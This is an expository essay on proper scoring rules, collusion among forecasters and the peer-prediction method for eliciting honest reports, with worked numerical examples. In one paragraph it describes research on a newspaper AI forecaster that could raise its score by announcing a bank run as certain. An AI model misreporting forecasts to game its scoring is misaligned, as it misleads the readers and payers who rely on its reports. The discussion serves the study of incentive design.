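# Proper scoring rules and peer prediction: eliciting beliefs from several agents at once

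## Beliefs, signals and honest reports: the basic concepts

Belief elicitation means asking people or other agents what they think is true, and paying them so that an honest answer is the most profitable one. A weather service may do this with its forecasters, a website with buyers who rate a camera, or a journal editor with referees. In each case, several agents hold beliefs that the party paying for their reports cannot observe.

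Agents have many reasons to report something other than their beliefs. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) list the usual ones in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*: forming an opinion takes time and mostly benefits others, some raters hold back bad ratings to be nice or because they fear retaliation, and some say whatever will make them look good. A flat fee fixes none of these problems. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that an agent who earns the same for any answer has no reason to spend even a little effort on finding the right one.

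So the payment has to depend on what the agent says, and the payer needs something to compare it with.

### Will the payer ever learn the answer?

For many questions, the payer eventually learns the true answer. It rains tomorrow or it doesn't, and a firm that asks its staff to forecast next quarter's sales will have the figures once the quarter ends. The payer can then score reports against outcomes, and doesn't have to check every one. In Lehmann's example, experts report whether they think the findings of ten studies will replicate. If there is some chance that the payer will rerun one of the studies and pay according to the result, the experts have a reason to be honest about all ten.

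For other questions, payment can't be based on an observed outcome. Nobody will ever publish the true "quality" of a restaurant, and only the patient in a drug trial knows whether she felt dizzy. A forecast about the next century has an outcome, but it comes too late to pay the forecaster. Lehmann adds a case in which the outcome arrives on time but makes the payment worthless. An employee who gets her bonus at the end of the quarter only if the firm still exists does best to report a zero risk of bankruptcy, whatever she thinks the risk is.

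Outcomes can also depend on the reports. Miller and colleagues mention an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, so that if she rates the candidate badly, the rejection always confirms her rating. A report can also make itself wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised epidemic in which officials impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of a wave exceeds one half, and a wave comes exactly when they do not. No forecast can be correct here, because a high one prevents the wave and a low one lets it happen. They propose asking for two forecasts, one for the case with distancing and one for the case without.

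When no usable outcome exists, the payer has little besides other agents' reports to check a report against. Peer prediction therefore scores one agent's report against another's, using arithmetic from the easier case where a usable outcome does exist.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. The rule is strictly proper if an agent's expected payment is highest only when the agent states the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, distinguish strictly proper rules from merely proper ones, under which an honest report maximizes the expected payment but other reports may do equally well. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because it pays the same for every report.

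Some sensible-looking payment formulas reward agents for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose the payer pays an agent, in euros, the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event has probability 0.7 and says so, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 euros. If she claims to be certain of the event, she expects 0.70 euros. Gneiting and Raftery note that this "linear" score is intuitively appealing but not proper.

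The quadratic rule repairs the fault. In the version that Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, use, an agent who states the probability $y$ receives $2y - y^2$ if the event happens and $1 - y^2$ if it does not. Count the event as 1 and its absence as 0, and both payments equal one minus the squared distance between her number and the outcome. If she believes the probability is $p$, she expects

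$$E(y) = p(2y - y^2) + (1-p)(1 - y^2) = 1 - p + 2py - y^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $y$ is $2p - 2y$, which is zero only at $y = p$, and the second derivative is $-2$ everywhere, so $y = p$ is the one maximum. The rule is strictly proper. An honest report earns $1 - p + p^2$ on average, and subtracting the earnings from any other report gives

$$E(p) - E(y) = p^2 - 2py + y^2 = (p - y)^2.$$

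The expected loss from stating $y$ when believing $p$ is the squared distance between them. An agent who believes 0.7 and says 0.9 gives up 0.04 on average. If she says 0.75, she gives up only 0.0025. Small lies therefore lower her expected score very little, which is a problem if she has some outside reason to misreport.

Under the quadratic rule, an agent who must pick her report from a short menu of numbers picks the one closest to her belief, because her expected score falls with the squared distance between the two. Several peer-prediction schemes rely on this.

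The other common rule is the logarithmic one, which pays $\ln y$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-y)$ if it does not. The expected payment has derivative $p/y - (1-p)/(1-y)$, which falls as $y$ rises and is zero only at $y = p$, so the logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. Reporting $y$ instead of $p$ lowers the expected payment by $p\ln\frac{p}{y} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-y}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under this rule, the available report closest to the agent's belief is not always the best one. Suppose an agent believes 0.10 and must choose between 0.01 and 0.20. Under the quadratic rule she chooses 0.01, which is slightly closer. Under the logarithmic rule her expected loss would be about 0.14 for 0.01 and only about 0.04 for 0.20, because the logarithm heavily penalizes near-certain reports that turn out wrong. An agent who reports 0 for an event that then happens owes an infinite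 amount.

Logarithmic payments are never positive, but the payer can add a constant to any strictly proper rule, or multiply it by a positive number, and it stays strictly proper. Miller and colleagues use the multiplier to make careful work worth the effort. Authors also use different sign conventions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write the quadratic and logarithmic rules as penalties that the agent wants to minimize. They trace the quadratic rule to Brier in 1950, the logarithmic rule to Good in 1952, and the first clear statement of the general condition to McCarthy in 1956.

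According to Boeken and colleagues, McCarthy also stated an assumption that most later work leaves implicit, that neither the forecaster nor the payer can influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this assumption fails. A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the reaction the paper assumes, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning that publishing one makes the probability of a run equal to it. Under the quadratic rule, an honest 0.1 or 0.9 earns 0.91 on average. A forecaster who understands how readers react earns more by announcing that a run is certain, which makes both the probability of a run and the expected payment 0.946. Oesterheld and colleagues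 prove that every strictly proper rule can reward such misreporting, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists.

The derivations above also assume risk neutrality, meaning that the agent cares only about the expected payment and values a sure 50 cents the same as an even chance of a euro. A cautious agent prefers the sure 50 cents. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of her payment and her belief is 0.7, she does best under the quadratic rule to state about 0.65, because a number nearer the middle makes the two possible payments more alike. A payer who knows how the agent values money can adjust the payments to compensate. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, since even a cautious agent wants the highest chance of winning. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) proposes peer-prediction schemes under which honesty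 is best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

### Signals, and what one buyer can infer about another

An agent starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities, and then observes a signal, such as a meal, a manuscript or a week with a new camera. Bayes' rule combines the two into her posterior, the probabilities she holds afterwards. A signal is private if only she sees it. It is public if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone sees it, everyone knows that everyone sees it, and so on without end. Aumann (1976) formalized common knowledge in *Agreeing to disagree*.

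Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example. A product is of type H (good) or type L (poor), and nobody can observe the type directly. Each buyer has either a good experience, h, or a bad one, l. The probability of h is 0.85 if the type is H and 0.45 if it is L, and every buyer initially assigns H a probability of 0.5. Given the type, buyers' experiences are independent of one another.

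Before trying the product, a buyer expects h with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.45 = 0.65.$$

Now she tries it and has a good experience. Her probability for type H rises to $0.5 \times 0.85 / 0.65 \approx 0.65$ (that this matches the chance of h is an accident of rounding), and her probability that some other buyer also sees h becomes

$$0.654 \times 0.85 + 0.346 \times 0.45 \approx 0.71.$$

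After a bad experience her probability for H drops to $0.5 \times 0.15 / 0.35 \approx 0.21$, and her probability that another buyer sees h becomes

$$0.214 \times 0.85 + 0.786 \times 0.45 \approx 0.54.$$

The 2004 draft has 0.51 instead of 0.71 at this step. This is a misprint, as the draft's later calculation uses 0.71.

Even a disappointed buyer thinks the next buyer will probably be happy, but she puts the probability at 0.54, while a satisfied buyer puts it at 0.71. Peer prediction relies on this difference. Miller and colleagues call the condition stochastic relevance, meaning that different signals lead an agent to different beliefs about another agent's signal. The condition would fail if good and poor products pleased buyers equally often, because a buyer's experience would then give her no information about the type, and so none about anyone else's experience. It would also fail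 for a buyer who was already certain of the type. Miller and colleagues show that otherwise it fails only by coincidence.

The calculation relied on the common prior assumption, which says that all agents begin with the same probabilities and know this of one another. Any difference between their beliefs must then come from their signals. Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. The assumption is convenient but hard to defend as a description of people. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists readily let people differ in their tastes but were so unwilling to let them differ in their prior probabilities.

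### What "honesty pays" can mean

Honesty can be the best policy in a stronger or a weaker sense. A dominant strategy is a way of reporting that is best whatever the other agents report. If the payer will see the outcome and uses a strictly proper rule, honesty is a dominant strategy for a risk-neutral agent who cannot affect the event, since nobody else's report enters her payment. (Forecasters who collude to share their winnings are another matter.)

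When the payer scores agents against one another, each agent's best report depends on what the others do, and the most one can usually hope for is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's strategy for turning signals into reports earns her the highest expected payment, given her own signal and provided that the others keep to their strategies. The equilibrium is truthful if every agent's strategy is to report honestly. Miller and colleagues observe that honesty is an equilibrium even with no payments at all, because lying then makes no difference to what anyone earns. They therefore look for strict equilibria, in which an agent who lies while the others are honest expects to earn less. Even a strict equilibrium need not be the only equilibrium.

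### The optimistic rater

Now suppose one buyer violates the common prior assumption. She has always liked this manufacturer, so she gives type H a prior probability of 0.9, while everyone else gives it 0.5. She agrees with the others about how often each type pleases its buyers. Before trying the product, she expects another buyer to see h with probability $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.81$. After a bad experience, her probability for H falls to $0.9 \times 0.15 / 0.19 \approx 0.71$, and her probability that another buyer sees h falls to $0.711 \times 0.85 + 0.289 \times 0.45 \approx 0.73$.

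| | Prior of H | Chance that another buyer sees h, before own signal | after own h | after own l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other buyers | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Optimistic rater | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

She is the awkward test case for each of the schemes that follow. Her signal is l, so she would truthfully report her experience as "bad". But her truthful forecast for the next buyer is 0.73, which is higher than the others' forecasts even after a good experience. A payer who saw only her forecast and assumed the common prior would conclude that she had liked the product.

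## Scoring each forecaster against the outcome

A payer who will learn the outcome can get an honest forecast from the optimistic rater. Suppose the payer can check the next buyer's experience with the product and pays every buyer for a forecast of it by the quadratic rule. After her bad experience, the optimistic rater puts the chance of h at 0.73, so she states 0.73, while other disappointed buyers state 0.54. If she also stated 0.54, her expected payment would fall by about 0.04, the squared distance between the two numbers. Stating the number halfway between them would lower it by about 0.01.

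Honesty is a dominant strategy here, so a buyer doesn't have to work out what the other buyers believe or whether they are honest, and the buyers don't need a common prior. The payer doesn't need to know their priors either, because he can pay for a forecast of 0.73 without knowing whether it came from a good experience or an optimistic prior.

Other people's forecasts can still change her mind. If she sees that everyone else says 0.54 and concludes that they know something she doesn't, she does best to report her updated belief. If she concludes that they are too pessimistic, she does best to report 0.73 and be scored against the next buyer's outcome. If the others actually have the right prior, her score will be worse by about 0.04 per forecast on average, but she doesn't expect this loss, so it gives her no reason to hide her view.

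### Forecasters who share their winnings

All of this assumes that each forecaster cares only about her own payment. Forecasters who can talk to each other and split the money can earn more than they would by reporting honestly.

Suppose three forecasters believe that the chance of rain tomorrow is 40%, 50% and 90%. If they report honestly and it rains, the quadratic rule pays them 0.64, 0.75 and 0.99 euros, or 2.38 in total. If it stays dry, they get 0.84, 0.75 and 0.19, or 1.78 in total. Now suppose they all report 60%, the average of their beliefs. Each gets 0.84 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the group gets 2.52 or 1.92. The group is 0.14 euros better off whatever the weather, and can divide the extra so that every member gains.

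This works because the quadratic score is concave in the report. If you plot the payment against the stated number, for either outcome, the curve bends downwards, so three payments for the average report add up to more than the payments for the three separate reports. Write $x = 1$ for rain and $x = 0$ for no rain, $y_i$ for the honest reports and $\bar y$ for their average. The group's gain is

$$\sum_i \left[1-(x-\bar y)^2\right] - \sum_i \left[1-(x-y_i)^2\right] = \sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2.$$

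The right-hand side doesn't contain $x$, so the gain is the same in both outcomes. Here the gain is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.14. If the forecasts were three times as far apart, the gain would be nine times as large.

Simon French pointed out this problem for concave rules in 1985. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (2011), Chun and Shachter proved that, for a yes-or-no event, every strictly proper rule has this problem whenever the colluders disagree. They call the riskless gain arbitrage.

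Under any strictly proper rule, the gap between a forecaster's payment if it rains and her payment if it doesn't increases with the probability she states. The colluders look for a number $q$ whose gap equals the average of the gaps for their honest reports. If they all report $q$ instead, the difference between the group's rainy-day total and its dry-day total stays the same, so both totals change by the same amount. This amount is positive because, under a strictly proper rule, someone who believes the probability of rain is $q$ expects a report of $q$ to earn more than any other report, and so expects the group's total to rise. Since the change is the same in both outcomes, the total rises whether or not it rains.

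The best number to agree on varies with the rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the three forecasters should average the logarithms of their odds, which gives about 65% and a sure gain of about 0.40. If a rule isn't concave, reporting the plain average may not guarantee a gain. In Chun and Shachter's example, which uses the spherical rule, a third common strictly proper rule, forecasters who believe 0.1 and 0.4 always gain by both reporting 0.275, but not always by both reporting the plain average, 0.25.

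Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each person exactly what an honest report would have earned, submits the pooled forecast for everybody and keeps the difference. The owner makes a sure profit without knowing anything about the weather. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) extends this to events with more than two outcomes. For the common scoring rules, it identifies the one pooled forecast that gives such an intermediary the largest guaranteed profit, and shows that the profit is the same in every outcome.

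Forecasters can gain by colluding only if they disagree, and by Aumann's theorem those with a common prior no longer disagree once their posteriors are common knowledge. The optimistic rater and another disappointed buyer have different priors, so they can share everything they know and still believe 0.73 and 0.54. If both report about 0.64, their combined score rises by about 0.02 whatever the outcome.

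When the forecasters all report the average, a payer who uses the quadratic rule and only wants that average pays a little more and still gets the right number. Otherwise she is worse off, since three reports of 60% look like a consensus and hide that one forecaster is nearly sure of rain. She also can't tell which forecasters are good.

### Payments that colluders cannot beat

A simple scheme for two forecasters pays each her own quadratic score minus the other's. The subtracted part doesn't depend on her own report, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. The two payments always add up to zero, so the pair can't gain by coordinating.

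With three forecasters, the natural extension is to pay each her own score minus the average score of the others, as Kilgour and Gerchak proposed in 2004. Chun and Shachter show that any coalition of some but not all of the forecasters can exploit this scheme. If the 40% and 90% forecasters both report 65%, together they gain 0.0625 euros in either weather, and the honest 50% forecaster loses the same amount. Market scoring rules, which pay each forecaster in a sequence for improving on the previous forecast, have the same weakness if outsiders report between the colluders. Chun and Shachter had hoped to find a strictly proper mechanism without arbitrage, but wrote that "it seems unlikely" that one exists.

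Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, got most of the way. With $n$ forecasters whose reports add up to $Y$, they pay forecaster $i$

$$\left(Y-\tfrac n2\right)^k + k\,(x-y_i)\left(Y-\tfrac n2\right)^{k-1},$$

where $k$ is an even number. For any given reports by the others, this is a strictly proper rule. The total payment to a coalition depends only on the sum of its members' reports, so moving everyone to the average gains nothing. If every report lies between $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$, and $k$ is larger than $(n+2)/(2\epsilon)$, then raising the sum costs the coalition money if it stays dry and lowering it costs money if it rains.

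Very high powers lead to very large payments. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, $k$ has to exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that the payer might owe as much as $10^{13}$. She can scale all payments down, but then forecasters whose reports average about a half earn almost nothing whatever they say. Near-certain reports also break the guarantee. With $k = 2$ and reports of 0, 0, 0, 0.98 and 0.98, the last two forecasters can both earn more by switching to 0.97 together. Each then gets 0.857 rather than 0.821 when it is dry, and 0.297 rather than 0.281 when it rains.

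The honesty guarantee can also fail when a forecaster thinks the others' reports track the weather. For any fixed reports by the others, she does best to state her belief. But with a large $k$, her error matters much more when their reports are extreme, so she can gain by stating something else. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, found the same fault in several older mechanisms.

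Freeman and colleagues also offer cruder rules that don't limit the reports. One pays a euro if the forecaster was on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise. Colluders can't exploit this rule, but a forecaster who believes 60% loses nothing by saying 95%. Adding a payment equal to the score of the median report helps, because any misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected payment for some reports by the others and never raises it.

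A strictly proper rule without arbitrage does exist, whatever the reports. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out one that he devised with Tim Roughgarden. Like the schemes above, it is a contract function, meaning a formula that turns everybody's reports and the outcome into payments. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving out a factor of two, forecaster $i$ receives

$$-(x-y_i)^2 + (n-1)^2\,(x-\bar y_{-i})^2 - c\,r_i.$$

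Here $\bar y_{-i}$ is the average of the others' reports, $r_i$ is the average probability the others gave to the outcome that occurred, and $c$ is any positive number. Forecaster $i$'s report appears only in the first term, which is her quadratic score without the constant. So honesty is a dominant strategy, even if she thinks the others know more than she does. With two forecasters and $c = 0$, the formula is again the difference of two scores.

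To see why colluders can't profit, write $e_i = x - y_i$ for each forecaster's error and $E$ for the sum of all the errors. Then $(n-1)(x-\bar y_{-i})$ is just $E - e_i$, and the first two terms become

$$(E-e_i)^2 - e_i^2 = E^2 - 2E\,e_i.$$

The square of her own error no longer appears. For a coalition of $k$ members whose errors sum to $e_C$, the total is $kE^2 - 2E\,e_C$. This depends on their reports only through their sum, so they gain nothing by all reporting their average.

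The colluders could still change the sum. Let $e_O$ be the outsiders' total error, so that $E = e_C + e_O$. The coalition's total is then

$$(k-2)\,e_C^2 + (2k-2)\,e_C\,e_O + k\,e_O^2.$$

If it rains, nobody's error is negative, and raising the coalition's reports makes $e_C$ smaller, so this total can't go up. If it stays dry, the same holds for lowering the reports. The last term of the payment guarantees a loss in both cases. For example, if the colluders raise their reports and it rains, each one's higher probability of rain increases $r_i$ for her partners and lowers their pay. Any change to the coalition's average therefore loses money in one of the two outcomes.

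For the three forecasters with beliefs of 40%, 50% and 90%, the group totals come out as follows, with $c$ small enough to ignore.

| Reports | Separate quadratic scores, rain | Separate quadratic scores, dry | Contract function, rain | Contract function, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (40%, 50%, 90%) | 2.38 | 1.78 | 1.44 | 3.24 |
| All 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 | 1.44 | 3.24 |
| All 70% | 2.73 | 1.53 | 0.81 | 4.41 |

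As the last row shows, the contract function makes saying 70% a gamble, but colluders may still like the odds. Neyman gives an example in which three forecasters all believe the chance of rain is 50%. If they say so, each gets 0.75 whether or not it rains. If they all claim to be certain of rain, each gets nothing when it rains and 3 when it doesn't, for an expected payment of 1.5. The total paid to all $n$ forecasters is $(n-2)E^2$, so the group earns most when everyone is badly wrong. With ten forecasters, each could collect 80 euros for a shared mistake, even though her own report never changes her payment by more than one euro, so it is hard to imagine a payer using this contract.

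Neyman uses the term "expected arbitrage" for a misreport that every colluder expects to raise the group's total score. He left open whether any strictly proper rule for three or more forecasters prevents it, and no later work seems to have settled the question.

Edwards (2024) claimed to solve this problem in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, but withdrew the paper two months later without publishing a reason. His two mechanisms add a random element, meant to stop forecasters from coordinating dishonest reports in advance, but randomness alone doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a payer pairs forecasters at random and pays each her score minus her partner's. Two colluders in the same pair gain nothing, as before. But if the 40% and 90% forecasters are each paired with an outsider and both report 65%, their combined pay rises by 0.125 whether or not it rains, because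 their total score rises by that amount and the outsiders' scores don't change. With four forecasters, the colluders land in different pairs two times in three, and with many forecasters almost always. Colluding never lowers their combined pay, so they can agree on 65% before the draw.

### Paying only the best forecaster

Many payers rank the forecasters and give a prize only to the top one, instead of paying each forecaster by score. Forecasting tournaments and machine-learning contests usually work this way. Such a prize breaks the incentive for honesty even if nobody colludes.

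Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9, and the one with the better quadratic score wins. If both are honest, the 0.8 forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a chance of 0.2. If she exaggerates and says 0.95, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has a chance of 0.8. The winner of a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, about college basketball results, described using a similar strategy on purpose. He modelled the games, then modelled what his competitors would submit, and looked for the entry most likely to finish in the prizes.

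No fixed formula for picking the winner can cure this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest without any randomness can't make honesty strictly best, because a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports and the contest has only a few possible results. Their remedy is a lottery. Forecaster $i$ out of $n$ wins with probability

$$\frac1n + \frac1n\Big(S_i - \text{average score of the others}\Big),$$

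where $S_i$ is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1. These probabilities always add up to one, and the forecaster's own report affects her chance only through her own score, so honesty is a dominant strategy. In the example, the 0.8 forecaster expects to win with probability 0.505 if she is honest and 0.494 if she says 0.95. The lottery also takes care of risk attitudes, since there is only one prize and everyone wants the best chance of it.

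The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With $n$ forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, which is 2% in a field of a hundred. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the probability that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Forecasters then have an incentive to report honestly only if they regard the events as independent, which is plausible for unrelated questions but not for the results of fifty states in one election.

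Neither lottery prevents collusion, because both use Kilgour and Gerchak's formula. If the 40% and 90% forecasters in the three-person group both report 65%, their combined chance of winning the prize rises by about two percentage points, whatever the weather.

### What people do in the laboratory

Although the quadratic rule is strictly proper, participants in early experiments tended to report probabilities too close to 50% under it, which economists attributed to risk aversion. The usual correction is the binarized scoring rule, which keeps the quadratic formula but pays in chances of winning a prize, much like Miller and colleagues' lottery tickets. A participant who reports probability $q$ wins with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the event happens and $1-q^2$ if it doesn't.

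Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule in a setting where they knew the right answer. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh saw the chance that it had picked the red one, say 8 in 10. The students then had to state that chance, for a prize of $8. The instructions said that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, and for any number the students considered, the screen showed their chance of winning if the urn was red and if it was blue.

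Of all the reports, 41.5% were wrong, by about 17 percentage points on average, and 85% of the students misreported at least once. A quarter of the reports were wrong when the true chance was 50%. More than half were wrong for the other values, and most of those errors were towards 50%.

The students had understood the question well enough. When Danz and colleagues still told a second group of 60 that accuracy was best but removed all the numbers about winning chances, false reports fell to 21.7% and the pull towards 50% disappeared. A third group saw their winning chances only after each round, and their false reports rose from 21.7% at the start to 34.2% by the last two rounds, as they learned how the payments worked. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any belief and report brought the rate down to 32.5%, though that drop could be random.

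So the incentives themselves led people to misreport, and it is easy to see how from the numbers on the screen. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 70% cuts her winning chance from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%, and the large gain on blue can make the false report look better than the true one. Some students wrote that they stuck to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize either way. How cautious a student was in separate choices between gambles didn't predict whether she misreported, which suggests that risk aversion, which the binarized rule corrects for, wasn't the main problem.

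The bias can also change what a researcher concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. When participants did not see the payment numbers, men were more overconfident than women, which explained part of the gap in entry, as in the original study. The difference in confidence vanished when participants saw the numbers.

Giving up on proper rules would be hasty. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which strictly proper payments got better answers than improper ones, and improper ones got better answers than no payment. But newer results are less favorable. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the experimental tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular methods discourage honest reports. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran,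 Burdea and Woon compared several methods online with a plain unpaid question. According to 190researchblog, they found that the sophisticated methods didn't always give better data.

One option is to tell forecasters that they will earn the most by reporting honestly, without showing them the formula. Students in the group that saw no numbers could ask for the exact payment rule afterwards, and only one of the 60 did. I doubt this would work with the Kaggle winner.

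Another approach is to correct the reports afterwards, as Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009. The payer asks each person about events with known probabilities and measures how far the answers differ from those probabilities. If someone says 65% whenever the true chance is 70%, the payer treats her later reports of 65% as 70%. This works whatever the cause of the distortion, but it assumes that people distort their own uncertain beliefs in the same way as probabilities they are given.

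## The peer-prediction method: scoring a report by how well it predicts another

If the payer never sees the outcome, another buyer's report can be used in its place. In the peer-prediction method, which Miller and colleagues proposed, each buyer says only whether her experience was good or bad. The payer turns her report into a forecast of another buyer's experience, then uses a strictly proper scoring rule to pay her according to how well that forecast fits the other buyer's report.

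Economists already knew the underlying idea from auctions. In 1985 and 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that a seller can get bidders with correlated private information to reveal it by making each bidder's payment depend on what the others report. Johnson, Pratt and Zeckhauser built payments of this kind out of proper scoring rules in 1990. Miller and colleagues applied the idea to product reviews, refereeing and hiring committees in a 2005 journal article.

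### Why paying for agreement fails

Paying a buyer one euro if her report matches another buyer's can reward her for lying. A buyer who saw l still expects the other buyer to see h with probability 0.54. If the other buyer is honest, she earns 0.54 euros on average by reporting h and 0.46 by reporting l, so she reports h. A satisfied buyer also reports h, so the payer learns nothing. Someone who has a bad experience with an eBay seller whose record is spotless has an even stronger incentive to misreport. At best, paying for agreement elicits what buyers expect each other to say.

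Under this scheme, a buyer does best to say h whenever she thinks the other buyer is more likely than not to say h. She puts that probability at 0.54 after a bad experience and 0.71 after a good one, so she does best to say h either way. The payer has to move the break-even point from one half to somewhere between those two numbers.

### From a report to a forecast

The peer-prediction method does this in four steps.

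1. Each buyer privately reports h or l to the payer.
2. The payer picks another buyer, whose report will serve as the peer report.
3. Using the common prior and Bayes' rule, the payer computes how likely the peer is to see h, given what the first buyer reported. In the running example this is 0.71 if she said h and 0.54 if she said l.
4. The payer treats that number as her forecast and scores it against the peer report with a strictly proper rule.

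With the logarithmic rule, the payments are as follows.

| Her report | Forecast the payer assigns her | Payment if the peer says h | Payment if the peer says l |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.71 | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| l | 0.54 | −0.62 | −0.77 |

(The payer can add 1.24 to every entry so that nobody owes money.) Saying h instead of l earns her 0.28 more if the peer says h and 0.48 less if the peer says l. She should therefore say h only if she thinks the probability that the peer will say h is above 0.63, a threshold that lies between 0.54 and 0.71.

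After a bad experience, an honest l earns her

$$0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

on average, and a false h earns

$$0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 \approx -0.75.$$

(The second number is −0.76 if the probabilities aren't rounded first.) After a good experience, the expected score is −0.60 for honestly reporting h and −0.67 for falsely reporting l. The honest report has the higher expected score in both cases, even though a buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the peer will probably report h.

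The proof for any number of signals is short. Write $g(s' \mid s)$ for the probability that the peer observes $s'$ when she has observed $s$, and $R(s', q)$ for the payment to someone who stated the probabilities $q$ when $s'$ turned up. If the peer is honest, a buyer who observed $s$ and reports $a$ expects

$$\sum_{s'} g(s' \mid s)\, R\big(s',\, g(\cdot \mid a)\big).$$

Because $R$ is strictly proper, this sum is largest only when the stated probabilities $g(\cdot \mid a)$ equal her actual ones, $g(\cdot \mid s)$. By stochastic relevance, every report other than $s$ implies different probabilities. So $a = s$ is her unique best report, and honest reporting is a strict equilibrium.

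The buyer can report what she saw without calculating anything, but she needs to believe that the payer will do the updating correctly and that the peer will be honest.

Buyers can also report one after another. The payer publishes each report, updates the prior before the next one, and scores each buyer against the next. Honesty remains an equilibrium, but a one-sided public record leaves little incentive for it. Under the quadratic rule, a disappointed buyer who reports first loses about 3 cents on average by saying h. If ten earlier buyers have all said h, a disappointed buyer loses only about five millionths of a euro, because one bad experience barely changes what she expects the next buyer to report.

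The last buyer to report has nobody to be scored against, so she might say anything. The buyer before her then has no reason to be honest either, and the same holds for every earlier buyer. Miller and colleagues prevent this by keeping the last three reports secret until all three are in, and scoring those buyers against one another in a ring.

### Paying for attention

So far we have assumed that the buyer observes her signal without effort. If she doesn't try the product, her best report is h, and her average payment is −0.656 euros. If she tries it and reports honestly, her average payment is −0.632 euros, so the method gives her only 0.024 euros more for trying it.

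The payer can multiply every payment by the same number to cover the cost of effort. If trying the product costs a buyer one euro's worth of effort, that number has to be above 41. To ensure that no buyer loses money, the payer must also add about 52 euros to every payment, and the average buyer then receives about 25 euros for one euro of effort.

Miller and colleagues suggest making buyers fund each other's payments. With at least three buyers, the payer can subtract from each buyer's score the score of another buyer, chosen so that the first cannot influence it, and the payments always sum to zero. Some buyers will lose money, so the payer has to collect deposits beforehand.

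*Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) replaces the scoring rule with a computer search for the cheapest payment table under which honesty is still best. In the running example, the payer can pay 8.75 euros when both buyers say h, 16.25 when both say l, and nothing when they differ. An attentive, honest buyer then earns on average one euro more than someone who always gives the same answer, and the average payment is 6.69 euros instead of 25. This table again pays for agreement, but it pays nearly twice as much when the buyers agree on the less common answer.

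### When the payer has the wrong prior

The payer's forecast has to match the rater's own, but for the optimistic rater it doesn't. After her bad experience, she expects the peer to say h with probability 0.73. The payer assumes that she started from 0.5 like everyone else, and so will put that probability at 0.54 if she says l and 0.71 if she says h.

| Buyer | Her own chance that the peer says h | Expected payment for saying h | Expected payment for saying l |
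|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, saw h | 0.71 | −0.60 | −0.67 |
| Ordinary, saw l | 0.54 | −0.76 | −0.69 |
| Optimistic, saw l | 0.73 | −0.58 | −0.66 |

She lies and says that she liked the product. Under the quadratic rule, an agent who has to choose from a few numbers picks the one nearest her belief. Her belief is well above the midpoint between 0.54 and 0.71, about 0.62, so she chooses 0.71.

Smaller disagreements about the prior do not remove the incentive to be honest. In the running example, the payer assumes that all buyers have a prior of 0.5 for H, but buyers whose prior is between about 0.29 and 0.74 still do best by reporting honestly.

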